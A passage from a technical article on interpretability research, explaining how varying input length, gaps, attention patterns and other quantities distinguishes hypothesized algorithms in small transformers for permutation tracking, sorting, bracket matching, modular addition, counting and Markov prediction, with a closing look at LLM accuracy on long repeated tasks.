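| Parallel (three objects only) | No limit from depth | Straight to the last position, by a fixed layer | Jumps to 100% at a fixed layer |
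| Associative | 4,096 steps | Twice as far with each layer | Doubles with each layer, reaching 100% at layer 7 |
| Parity-associative | 4,096 steps | Parity goes straight to the last position; the rest moves twice as far with each layer | Doubles with each layer, but a probe can read the parity of every order from an early layer |

The trained models fell into two clusters, one with the associative pattern and one with the parity-associative pattern. Every model fell into the same cluster under patching as under probing. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or the parallel algorithm, although the parallel one would have worked for three objects.

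Some details also match the parity-associative algorithm numerically. In parity-associative models that tracked three objects, a probe at about the second layer assigned the correct order a probability of one third, as expected if the model has determined only the parity. These models have attention heads that focus on odd steps. The clearest one gave odd steps significantly more attention than even steps at 90% of the sequence lengths measured, compared with 3% for the closest match in an associative model. The algorithm requires such patterns, but finding them does not prove that a model uses it.

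### Ruling out one step per layer

The models' accuracy is enough to rule out the sequential algorithm, without any patching or probing. If each of the 12 layers adds one step, the last layer can combine at most 13 steps, since the first needs no combining. After step 13, such a model's accuracy would fall to chance, which is 17% for three objects and less than 1% for five. The real models were almost always right up to about 100 steps. With five objects, a single correct order at step 100 favours an accurate algorithm over guessing by more than 100 to 1.

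This argument applies only to a strict version of the hypothesis. A model that added nine steps in each layer could process 108 steps in 12 layers. It could hardly use a stored table, because five objects allow about 5 × 10^18 different sequences of nine permutations, but it might have some other method. The patching results are more useful here, because adding nine steps per layer would move the first step's effect the same distance in every layer, whereas in the trained models the distance grew roughly exponentially.

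Varying the number of layers gives further behavioural evidence. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) measured how many layers a network needs to track even permutations of five objects with 90% accuracy on whole sequences. Transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer, while a one-layer recurrent network learned the task for arbitrarily long sequences. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), 24-layer transformers learned the same task up to 128 steps, the longest sequence in the first round of experiments, whereas one step per layer would have allowed only 25.

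*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) provided the most direct test of the prediction that an extra layer doubles the reach. The task was to follow a chain of up to 16 lookups, each starting where the last one ended. In networks with two to six layers, adding one layer roughly doubled the longest chain they could learn. If each layer performed only one lookup, an extra layer would have lengthened it by one. The theory came before the experiment, which was designed to test it. The result describes which chain lengths networks can learn when training includes every tested length, so it does not predict where a trained network fails on longer inputs.

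### Where the two types of model differ

Li and colleagues tested both types of model on sequences of different lengths. Both were accurate up to about the training length of 100 steps, and then their accuracy dropped steeply, so the shape of the curve does not tell the two types apart.

The position of the drop does not follow from either algorithm. Merging in pairs through 12 layers could cover 4,096 steps, about 40 times the length at which the models failed. The drop occurs where the training range ends, so it is better evidence about the training data than about the limits of the algorithm. Coarse rounding is an unlikely cause in Pythia-160M, because the team used bfloat16 only to train models with more than 700 million parameters.

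Accuracy would also drop there if the models had learned a different procedure for each length. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) found signs that transformers trained to compose permutations of five objects learn largely isolated solutions for different sequence lengths. For the models of Li and colleagues, the probing results are some evidence against this explanation, because deeper layers encoded the order for exponentially longer sequences, as expected if the models use one procedure for all lengths. Those models also had to answer after every step, so each training sequence gave them practice at all lengths from 1 to 100.

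Scoring the same answers in a second way separates the two types. Li and colleagues checked whether each answer was exactly right and whether it had the right parity, and recorded the 98% cutoff length for both. The two cutoff lengths are equal in associative models, but in parity-associative models the cutoff for parity is "much longer" than the one for the exact order, as they put it in the published version of their paper.

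The algorithms explain this difference. A parity-associative model computes the parity separately, so it can lose the rest of the answer and still get the parity right. With three objects, it would then guess among the three orders with that parity, giving 33% accuracy on the exact order and 100% on parity. An associative model has no separate record of the parity, so both scores should fall together.

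Parity accuracy and exact-order accuracy should not fall at exactly the same rate, though. When an associative model gives one of the five wrong orders at random, three of the five have the wrong parity, so exact-order accuracy is already down to 96.7% when parity accuracy falls to 98%. The lengths at which the two accuracies reach 98% are practically the same on a steep curve but could be far apart on a gradual one. An experimenter who compared only these cutoff lengths might then mistake an associative model for a parity-associative one. Comparing the full curves would avoid this, because an associative model's parity accuracy can be predicted from its exact-order accuracy at every length.

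In later training runs, Li and colleagues classified each model as one of the two types after 10,000 training steps, using only its two curves, without waiting for the full probing and patching patterns to appear. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the types. Pythia models mostly became associative if they had first been trained on ordinary text and parity-associative if they had not. Model size made little difference.

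The curves were the basis for classifying these runs, so the runs are not independent evidence that the curves identify the mechanism. The team also tried to steer models towards one type, which is a better check. They first trained some models to predict only the parity, then switched to the full task. Judged by their curves, these models became parity-associative, including pretrained Pythia models that would normally have become associative. So the curves responded as expected to training that encourages the parity shortcut. As a control, the team trained models on sequences of random permutations, which did not change the proportion of each type.

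Another experiment lengthened the training sequences in stages, from 10 steps to 25, 50 and 100. After the 25-step stage, all five GPT-2 models tracked both the order and its parity perfectly at the trained lengths. Only the two that became associative could already handle 50 steps, so testing at twice the training length distinguished them from the three that became parity-associative.

Li and colleagues present the predicted probing and patching patterns before their results, and three of the four algorithms came from earlier work. They knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-associative algorithm and deliberately left its second part vague, so they may have devised it to describe models they had already examined. They report the steep drop and the two cutoff lengths as findings, without deriving them first. The hypothesis explains the difference between the cutoff lengths well, but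 that difference was not a prediction that could have failed.

These two algorithms may not explain how models follow ordinary text. Li and colleagues found the parity-associative pattern in a pretrained Pythia model when the task used sentences such as "Swap positions 2 and 3", although such models usually became associative when each step was a single token. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* examines larger language models and more realistic descriptions. It concludes that the models retrieve and combine the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than building up the state step by step across tokens or layers.

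### Two types of sorting network

Gatmiry and colleagues studied two-layer networks that sort lists of numbers, a task that needs only one attention layer. Each network receives K different whole numbers between 1 and N and outputs them in ascending order. At each output step, it has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it has just output. The team calls a network single-stage if it still sorts after the second attention layer is ablated, and two-stage if it does not.

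With K = 16 and N = 128, 26 of 100 random seeds produced two-stage networks. The initial weights in both layers had a standard deviation of 0.01. Raising this to 0.013 in the second layer made all 100 networks two-stage, while raising it to 0.012 in the first layer produced no two-stage networks. The team suggests that the layer with larger initial weights develops first. If the first layer solves the task early, training puts little pressure on the second to contribute.

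The steered networks had the same curves as the others, nearly flat for the two-stage type and declining for the single-stage type, except that some two-stage networks did worse when the second layer's initial weights were too large. This strengthens the case that the type of solution causes the difference in the curves, because the team changed the type directly and the curves changed with it. But the initial weights might still affect the curves in some other way.

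In a single-stage network, the attention layer gives most of its weight to the next few numbers above the current one, and later steps pick the correct number from these candidates. Gatmiry and colleagues counted how many numbers received an attention weight above 0.04. At the training length, the count was about 3.6 in single-stage networks and 1.5 in each attention layer of two-stage networks. At eight times that length, it was 8.7 in single-stage networks and 3.1 in the first layer of two-stage networks. Both counts more than doubled, so the two-stage network's advantage comes from starting with fewer candidates.

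Which layer a two-stage network relies on also depends on the gap between the current number and the next. When the gap is 1, most two-stage networks still get the step right without the second attention layer, because the first layer is often sufficient. At larger gaps they depend on the second layer. In 23 networks trained with K = 32 and N = 512, forcing the second attention layer to focus on a wrong number almost always made the network output that number. Forcing the first layer's direct contribution to the output had some effect at a gap of 1 but almost none at a gap of 20.

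At intermediate gaps, the first layer seems to give the second an upper limit for the next number, so the second only has to search between the current number and that limit. At typical gaps, the second layer gave its highest weight to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first.

### Longer lists are also more crowded

Gatmiry and colleagues attribute the declining curves to crowding, and we can calculate how quickly crowding increases with length. Two particular consecutive numbers, such as 7 and 8, are both in the list with probability K(K − 1)/(N(N − 1)). There are N − 1 such pairs, so a list contains K(K − 1)/N of them on average. A sorted list has K − 1 pairs of neighbours, so the share of neighbours that differ by exactly 1 is K/N. The table shows the result for N = 256.

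| Length K | Neighbours that differ by 1 | Average gap | Chance that the four numbers after a given one are all in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6% | 15.1 | 0.0008% |
| 64 | 25% | 4.0 | 0.35% |
| 128 | 50% | 2.0 | 6% |
| 256 | 100% | 1.0 | 100% |

Length is therefore a proxy for the mix of easy and hard cases in a test. If a network sorted lists of any length equally well when the numbers were far apart, but failed when they were close together, its performance would still decline with length.

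A single gap of 1 cannot explain why single-stage networks fail, because about 63% of random lists with K = 16 and N = 256 contain at least one such gap, and the networks sort these lists perfectly. Several close numbers in a row are a more likely cause, because they give the attention layer many candidates at once. The last column of the table shows that such runs almost never occur in training but are common at length 128.

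Gatmiry and colleagues separated crowding from length by testing networks on lists of the training length that consisted entirely of consecutive numbers in random order. Two-stage networks could sort these lists, but single-stage networks could not. Among networks trained on lists of 32 numbers, accuracy at each output step was 89% for single-stage networks and 100% for two-stage networks. If errors were independent, 89% accuracy per step would mean that only about 3% of lists were sorted completely correctly. The team estimates that a list consisting entirely of consecutive numbers would appear in training with an expected frequency of about 10^(−39).

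This is a much better test of the crowding account than the length curve. The number of items is the same as in training, so neither unfamiliar lengths nor extra attention dispersion can explain the errors. The result shows that crowding is enough to make single-stage networks fail, but not that it causes all of their errors on long lists, where attention also has more numbers to spread over. An experimenter could isolate the effect of that spreading by scoring only the output steps in long lists where the next number is far away.

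Varying the length of the training lists tested the account further. If single-stage networks fail on crowded lists because training rarely included them, training on longer lists, which are more crowded, should help. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 64 numbers did sort consecutive numbers perfectly. Longer lists also contain fewer large gaps, so networks trained on them should handle large gaps less well. Gatmiry and colleagues found that every network handled gaps up to a certain size and then failed abruptly, and that this size was smaller for networks trained on longer lists.

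The account also explains some of the variation in accuracy among the two-stage networks. When the training lists had only four numbers, none of these networks generalised perfectly, and some did much better than others. Networks whose first layer attended more to the list at a gap of 1 were more accurate at length 256 (correlation 0.77).

The composition of the input changes with length in other tasks too; for example, a longer random string of zeros and ones tends to contain more ones. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) trained transformers on the parity task and found that they were 100% accurate on strings with familiar numbers of ones, but roughly at chance on other strings. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) suggests that such networks count the ones and then check whether the count is odd, so they have trouble with counts that were rare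 in training.

Parity-associative models could have the same weakness. A random sequence of 100 permutations contains about 50 odd ones, and a sequence of 200 contains about 100. The models' parity score could fall on long sequences because the number of odd permutations is unfamiliar, even if length itself does no harm. Testing the models on sequences of 200 permutations with only 50 odd ones would distinguish these explanations.

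A task can have more than one kind of length. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* reports that a transformer handled programs with more operations than it had seen in training, as long as the longest chain of dependent operations was no longer than in training. Plotting accuracy against the number of operations would mix short-chain programs with long-chain ones.

Nobody appears to have derived the two sorting curves in advance. People who hold the common view that simpler solutions generalise better would have predicted the opposite. Under the RASP-L conjecture of Zhou and colleagues, transformers should tend to generalise on sorting, since a short program can sort lists of any length, yet 74 of the 100 networks with equal initial weights did not. The conjecture's condition on the training data allows for these failures, because random lists of 16 numbers do not rule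 out the single-stage solution. The crowding account was proposed to explain the observed curves, and the experiments on training length then tested it.

How well a curve identifies the type of network also depends on the number of attention heads. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks of the same width with two heads in each layer, every network was single-stage and sorted longer lists well. Even one-layer networks sorted longer lists well if they had two heads. A declining curve is therefore good evidence for the single-stage type among two-layer networks with one head per layer, but a flat curve is not evidence for the two-stage type unless one knows the number of heads.

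### The opposite result for finding the minimum

For the minimum-finding task, Gatmiry and colleagues used lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. Single-stage networks lost less accuracy than two-stage networks on longer lists. Two-stage networks make errors when several numbers are close to the minimum, while single-stage networks have more trouble with repeated numbers.

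Repeats may be difficult because their attention weights add up. If the minimum has a logit of a₁ and each of n copies of the second-smallest number has a logit of a₂, the minimum gets more weight than all the copies together only if a₁ − a₂ is greater than ln n. Any positive difference is enough when there is one copy, but with eight copies the difference has to exceed about 2.1.

The effect of length depends on which of these inputs become common. On average, about 0.2 other numbers lie within 50 of the minimum in a list of 16 numbers, compared with about 1.6 in a list of 128. Repeats remain rare, as the chance that a given number is repeated rises only from 0.4% to 3%. Inputs that trouble two-stage networks therefore become much more common in longer lists, while those that trouble single-stage networks become only slightly more common, which fits the reversed curves. This explanation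 also came after the measurements, and the team left a closer study of these networks to future work.

The third task was to make change by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits. Networks that relied more on the second attention layer tended to do better on larger sets of coins, as in the sorting task. But the networks did not split cleanly into two types, and the link between a network's type and its degradation curve was weaker than in sorting.

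## When should a test vary something other than length?

A test should vary something other than length when the hypotheses predict the same effect of length, as many pairs of hypotheses do. In the sorting experiments, for example, the clearest test kept the lists at their training length and narrowed the gaps between numbers. In general, a test should vary the quantity on which the hypotheses disagree and keep everything else fixed. The formal criteria for choosing test lengths work for any such quantity, but they can only rank tests that the experimenter has thought of.

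### Two rules for brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. Half the training strings were correctly nested and half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so either an equal-count rule or a nesting rule would classify them all correctly. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same two kinds.

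The rules disagree only on strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are incorrectly nested, such as "())(", so longer strings of the kinds used in training would not tell the rules apart. Long random strings would also help little, because they rarely have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses.

The team instead tested each network on 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, with lengths drawn as in training. With a lapse rate of 1% for both rules, a single answer to such a string favours one rule over the other by 99 to 1.

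Sixty-six networks accepted every string, as the equal-count rule predicts. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90% of the strings, close to what the nesting rule predicts, but only three of these rejected all of them. Many networks fell in between, although the paper describes rule-following as all-or-nothing. By the end of training, only 53% had settled on rejecting either at most 20% or at least 80% of the strings.

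A group of 12 networks accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise, a rule that the team had not designed into the data. The networks rejected about 55% of the test strings because that share began with a closing bracket. Half of all strings with ten opening and ten closing brackets begin with a closing one, and removing the 1 in 11 that are correctly nested raises this share to 55%. The average score alone would have hidden the rule because it looks like the result of guessing, but guessing would not produce the nearly identical answers that the networks gave on individual strings.

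These 12 networks cannot have relied on the first symbol for ordinary strings, because that rule wrongly accepts half of the strings with unequal totals. So a rule that explains a network's answers on inputs where two hypotheses disagree may not be the rule it uses on other inputs. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training. The rule remained only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero and tends to remove what a network does not need. Many other one-layer networks seem to have used it temporarily during training.

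Depth strongly affected which rule a network learned. Of the 66 networks that accepted everything, 61 had one layer, five had three layers and none had two. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule. Weight decay made every one-layer network learn the equal-count rule and pushed three-layer networks in the same direction, but it pushed two-layer networks towards nesting. Weight decay therefore doesn't favour one rule as simpler in every architecture. Changing only the initial weights or the order of the training data also sometimes moved a network's score by more than 90 percentage points.

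### A pattern that predicts a rule without producing it

The team also asked whether a network's attention on ordinary strings could predict which rule it would follow on the test strings. A string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets is correctly nested if its running total never falls below zero. In some two- and three-layer networks, an attention head gave every position with a negative running total more weight than any other position, or less weight than any other.

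Networks with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule. This was also true among networks with the same depth and weight decay, wherever their scores varied widely.

To test whether the networks depended on these patterns, the team ablated attention by giving all earlier tokens equal weight. Networks with heads that always favour positions with a negative running total then followed the nesting rule less. Networks with heads that favour positions where the running total has the same sign as at the end of the string followed the rule more, so their attention had been making them follow it less, even though it predicted the rule.

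This evidence has two weaknesses. The ablation flattened all attention heads at once, so other heads could have caused the effect, although ablating one head at a time showed the same trend more weakly. The result also depends on which strings are used to classify the heads. When the team used ordinary strings instead of the test strings, a quarter of the sign-matching heads changed type, and ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types. An attention pattern can therefore indicate a rule without helping to implement it, but this study doesn't show how common that is.

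The choice of strings matters for ablation as much as for accuracy. On ordinary strings, removing all attention patterns lowered accuracy by only 0.5% on average, so an experimenter who ablated attention only on those strings would have concluded that it hardly matters. The effect on ordinary strings was also only weakly correlated (0.24) with the effect on the test strings.

### Adding on a clock face

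Some tasks have no length to vary. In modular addition, every input is two numbers, a and b, and the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on this task, with 59 as the fixed number, and compared two hypotheses about how the models solve it.

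Under both hypotheses, the network first places each number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. The choice of k sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie.

The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described in similar networks, adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, since cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). The logit of a candidate answer c is then

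cos(w(a + b − c))

For the correct answer this is cos 0 = 1, whatever the two numbers are.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The first factor determines how far the midpoint is from the centre, and the second is a direction that depends only on the sum. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the midpoint of 1 and 3 is 0.87 from the centre. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although their sum is different, so this circle alone cannot distinguish the two pairs.

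The network still has to double the angle of the midpoint. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The logit of candidate c becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The correct answer's logit therefore depends on the difference between a and b under the Pizza hypothesis but not under the Clock hypothesis. Zhong and colleagues prove that a factor of cos(w(a − b)/2) appears in any linear combination of the two points' coordinates that treats a and b alike, so the dependence is a sign that the network adds the points before any non-linear step, even if the later steps differ from those in this example.

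Both kinds of network answered every validation example correctly, so accuracy doesn't show the difference. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, and a network uses several circles with different values of k. One Pizza network mainly used circles with k = 17, 3 and 44. By the formula, when a and b differ by 26, the first circle's factor is only 0.03, but the other two have factors of 0.53 and 0.34, so the network can still use them to identify the answer.

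The team therefore measured the correct answer's logit for every pair of numbers. They took its standard deviation among pairs with the same difference, averaged this over all differences, and divided the average by the standard deviation over all pairs. The resulting ratio, called distance irrelevance, is near 0 if the difference determines the logit and near 1 if the difference has no influence on it. It was 0.17 for a network whose attention always gave both numbers equal weight and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention.

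In a second test, the team removed all but one circle from the first network, so that the others could not compensate. Accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at particular differences, as the Pizza hypothesis predicts. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in this network's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. When they did the same to the network with ordinary attention, its accuracy did not depend on the difference.

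### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that both kinds of network run the same algorithm. They start from the observation that each neuron in the first feed-forward layer receives approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are constants specific to that neuron. If φ = ψ for every neuron that uses a given circle, the neurons' inputs depend on only two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint, multiplied by two. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the inputs depend on four quantities and form a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case produces the circle that the Clock algorithm requires.

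They then examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in the inputs to neurons using one circle, and the points filled a disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. The neurons in both networks were also most active when a and b were close together.

Largely the same group had made a weaker claim earlier that year. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposed that all these networks share a general template, in which each neuron responds to numbers close together on one circle and a few circles together identify the answer. In that account, Clock and Pizza could still be different ways of carrying out the template.

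The measured distance irrelevances of 0.17 and 0.85 still show that the two networks' outputs depend to different degrees on the difference between the numbers. But under the Clock hypothesis, the network adds angles before the feed-forward layer, and the correct logit is therefore independent of the difference. Measuring the logits tests only the second claim. A network might start from the Pizza midpoint and use later weights to remove most of the effect of the difference, so it could have a high distance irrelevance without using a Clock. Even at 0.85, the difference could account for up to 28% of the variance in the correct logits, so the network's outputs did not match the Clock prediction exactly.

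### Counting with few or many neurons

Two hypothesized algorithms may also produce the same output for every input but need different resources. *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) studies one-layer networks that report how often each token in a sequence occurs. For the sequence A B D D B B, the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3.

In relation-based counting, attention compares each token with all the others, and each match changes how much of one shared direction the token's vector contains. The feed-forward step needs only a single hidden neuron to read that amount.

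In inventory-based counting, the feed-forward step has a separate neuron for each symbol in the alphabet. The attention step can mix the tokens in fixed proportions, regardless of which symbols they are, and the network then adds a full copy of the current token. Only the neuron for the current token's symbol exceeds its threshold, by an amount proportional to the count. This strategy needs at least as many hidden neurons as there are symbols.

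Both strategies can count perfectly, so comparing accuracy at different lengths would not tell them apart. Some of the inventory-based networks also store a fixed mixing weight for every pair of positions and cannot process longer sequences. Behrens and colleagues therefore varied the size of the hidden layer, using an alphabet of 32 symbols and sequences of 10 tokens.

When the token vectors had at least 32 dimensions, several kinds of network came close to perfect accuracy with only one hidden neuron, which inventory-based counting cannot explain. Networks with fixed mixing or ordinary softmax attention needed about 32 hidden neurons. Softmax hinders relation-based counting because the attention weights always sum to 1, so a direction that all tokens share gets the same total weight whatever the count. Adding a start token that the network does not have to count solves this, because the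 token's share of the attention changes with the number of matches.

This test works only with small hidden layers. With 32 or more neurons, some architectures can use either strategy, and a few of the trained networks seemed to combine them. Changing the hidden layer also means training a new network, so the result shows which strategies an architecture can learn and is only indirect evidence about an existing network.

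### The dimension threshold

The number of dimensions d in each token's vector also affects counting. If d is at least the alphabet size T, the tokens' vectors can all be perpendicular, so the count of one symbol does not interfere with the count of another. If d is smaller, some pair of vectors must overlap by at least √((T − d)/(d(T − 1))), which is called the Welch bound. With 32 symbols, this minimum overlap is 0.18 at d = 16 and 0.31 at d = 8.

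Counts are whole numbers, so a network can tolerate some overlap before it outputs the wrong count. Behrens and colleagues calculated how many dimensions are enough for perfect accuracy with 32 symbols and sequences of length 10.

| Attention step | Hidden neurons | Dimensions that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixing | 32 | 29 |
| Comparison of tokens, without softmax | 1 | 30 |
| Comparison of tokens, without softmax | 32 | 12 |
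| Comparison with softmax and a start token | 1 | 8 |
| Comparison with softmax, no start token | 32 | 8 |

The trained networks roughly matched these values. Softmax lowers the threshold because it can suppress the small overlaps between different tokens. The threshold alone does not identify the strategy, though, because the table lists both 29 and 8 dimensions for inventory-based counting.

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar task, counting how often the last token occurs in a sequence. One solution builds a histogram of all tokens and needs at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has symbols. In the other, called CountAttend, the last token attends almost exclusively to its own copies. If there are c copies, each gets a weight of about 1/c, and the feed-forward step has to turn 1/c back into c. CountAttend needs far fewer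 dimensions, but the number of hidden neurons has to grow in proportion to the sequence length.

In a network of fixed size, the histogram solution should perform worse as the vocabulary grows at a constant sequence length, while CountAttend should perform worse as the sequence gets longer with a constant vocabulary. An experimenter could vary vocabulary size and sequence length separately and compare the effects.

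Yehudai and colleagues trained networks with 16, 32 and 64 dimensions on vocabularies of 16 to 512 symbols. In the abstract, they report a strict drop in performance where the vocabulary size equals the number of dimensions. But in the results section, they describe errors that grow steadily with vocabulary size and reach the level of guessing once the vocabulary is sufficiently larger than the number of dimensions. The errors grow more slowly in networks with more dimensions. These results support the idea that overlapping vectors limit counting, but not that performance drops suddenly when the two numbers are equal. Enlarging the vocabulary also makes each symbol rarer. In a sequence of 100 tokens, a symbol occurs about six times on average with a vocabulary of 16 but 0.2 times with a vocabulary of 512.

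When length was also varied, networks trained on sequences of 50 tokens began to make large errors as soon as the test sequences were longer. This failure is compatible with both solutions and could also come from untrained position vectors.

### Four predictors of the next state

In-context learning is a network's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state of a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The training sequences came from a fixed set of K chains, each with ten states and its own table of transition probabilities.

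The team compared the networks with four predictors. Two use only the statistics of the current sequence, and two identify which training chain produced it.

| Predictor | Evidence it uses | How it predicts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often each state has occurred | From those frequencies |
| 2-Gen | Which states have followed which | From what followed earlier occurrences of the current state |
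| 1-Mem | How often each state has occurred | Infers the training chain and uses its stored transition table |
| 2-Mem | Which states have followed which | Infers the training chain and uses its stored transition table |

On sequences from the training chains, 2-Gen and 2-Mem become harder to tell apart as the sequences get longer. 2-Gen estimates 90 independent probabilities from a sequence of n states, and by a standard approximation its predictions differ from the true ones by about 45/n nats on average. This is about 0.18 nats at length 256 and 0.0045 at length 10,000. 2-Mem soon identifies the right chain, after which its predictions are almost exact, so the two sets of predictions converge. On sequences from a new chain, 2-Mem has no correct table to retrieve, so its predictions still differ from 2-Gen's however long the sequence is.

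Gibson and colleagues therefore tested the networks on both training chains and new chains. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the networks' next-state probabilities and each predictor's, for many values of K and at many stages of training.

Early in training, nearly all networks were closest to 1-Gen. With fewer than about 94 chains, they moved to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. With more chains, they switched abruptly to 2-Gen, but many later drifted to 2-Mem. The team estimates that this drift stops at about 7,000 chains, extrapolating from how long the switch took in networks trained on fewer chains. Another method gave about 5,000. A network trained on a few hundred chains could therefore match 2-Gen at one stage and 2-Mem later, and a length test run only at the end of training would miss the change.

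The networks' attention patterns changed along with their outputs. In networks that matched 2-Gen, the second attention layer focused on states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state, a mechanism known as an induction head. In networks that matched 2-Mem, it averaged over the whole sequence to produce a vector that identified the chain. Patching this vector from a chain B sequence into a run on chain A made the network predict according to B's transition table.

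However, matching 2-Gen does not prove that a network has an induction head. When the team forced the second attention layer to weight all positions equally, which rules out an induction head, networks with large enough vectors still went through all four phases. The comparison also becomes less informative when K is large, because 1-Gen and 1-Mem then both give every state nearly the same probability.

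### Choosing the variable

An experimenter can find the right variable by listing what the output depends on under each hypothesis and choosing a quantity that appears in only one list. For Clock and Pizza, this is the difference between the two input numbers. The lists also show which score to use, since a quantity may change the correct logit while leaving accuracy at 100%. If no property of the input separates the hypotheses, the algorithms may still need different resources or arise under different training conditions, but testing this requires additional networks or checkpoints saved during training.

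Length is the right quantity to vary when the hypotheses predict different effects for it, as averaging and exact counting do, but varying a second quantity can make the test more specific. Suppose a network looks up one item among many and fails on long inputs. If attention dispersion is the cause, making the other items more similar to the target should make the network fail at shorter lengths. Lowering the target's logit advantage Δ from 8 to 7 reduces the length at which its weight reaches one half from about 3,000 items to about 1,100, according to the lookup formula derived earlier. If untrained position vectors are the cause, the same change should barely affect the length at which the network fails. The experimenter can check from the network's logits that Δ changed as intended.

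## What do the curves of large language models show?

Large language models often fail on long tasks even though they can do each step almost perfectly. Researchers usually plot the share of fully correct answers against the number of steps, and they have explained the decline in very different ways.

### Three explanations of the decline

The simplest explanation is that the model carries out a chain of steps, each with the same independent chance of error, which gives the exponential curve derived earlier. The error rate may instead rise as the task gets longer, which makes accuracy fall faster. It may also vary between inputs, which makes accuracy fall more slowly than the average error rate implies.

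All three cases in the table start with an average error rate of about 1% on a one-step task. The rising rate grows by a fiftieth of its value with each added step. The rate that varies between inputs is 0.1% for half the inputs and 1.9% for the other half.

| Steps | Same error rate throughout | Error rate rises with length | Error rate differs between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 89% | 91% |
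| 50 | 61% | 27% | 67% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.1% | 53% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0% | 30% |

The values in the last column fall slowly because the hard inputs fail early and the easy ones keep the average up. If the error rate rises with length and also differs between inputs, the two effects can partly cancel and leave a nearly exponential curve. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence for independent errors.

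Running every input twice would reveal differences in difficulty. At 100 steps, accuracy in the last column is 53%. If every input were equally likely to fail, both runs would succeed on 28% of inputs, but with these two groups, both succeed on 42%.

An error rate can rise because the text is getting longer or because earlier mistakes lead to new ones. The second cause does not affect a whole-sequence score, which counts an answer as correct only if every step is right, because the answer is already wrong after its first error. If a mistake doubled the risk of every later mistake, but the risk stayed constant until the first one, the whole-sequence curve would still be exactly exponential. The curve falls faster than an exponential only if the error rate rises even when every earlier step is correct.

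### A sharp drop on repeated operations

In *How Focused Are LLMs?*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave language models tasks that repeat one operation n times. In the simplest task, the model replaces each letter of a string with the next letter in an alphabet of 4 to 26 letters. The other tasks are adding two n-digit numbers and multiplying two strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics. To multiply the strings, the model applies a small multiplication table at each position and keeps track of an overall factor called the phase.

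The team ran the letter task on Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with code execution and web access switched off. They ran addition on four of these five models and the Pauli task on the two Gemini models.

Whole-sequence accuracy stayed near 100% on short inputs and then dropped rapidly towards zero, typically somewhere between 10 and 100 steps. These models can read at least 100,000 tokens, so the inputs were nowhere near too long to fit. Independent errors did not match the curves, and the team fitted this formula instead:

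accuracy = exp(−β₀ · α^(n−1) · n)

Here β₀ is the error rate on a one-step task and α is the factor by which the rate grows with each added step. When α = 1, the formula reduces to independent errors. With the illustrative values β₀ = 0.0001 and α = 1.1, accuracy is 99% at 20 steps, 85% at 40, 19% at 60 and practically zero at 80. If errors were independent and accuracy at 20 steps were the same, accuracy at 80 steps would be about 95%.

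Hou and colleagues conclude that earlier tokens affect the error rate of later ones. But the error rate in their formula depends on the total length of the answer, so it is the same for every token in that answer. To test their conclusion, an experimenter could record where each answer first goes wrong. The risk of a first error should rise as the answer goes on if earlier tokens cause the errors, but should already be high at the start of a long answer if total length matters instead.

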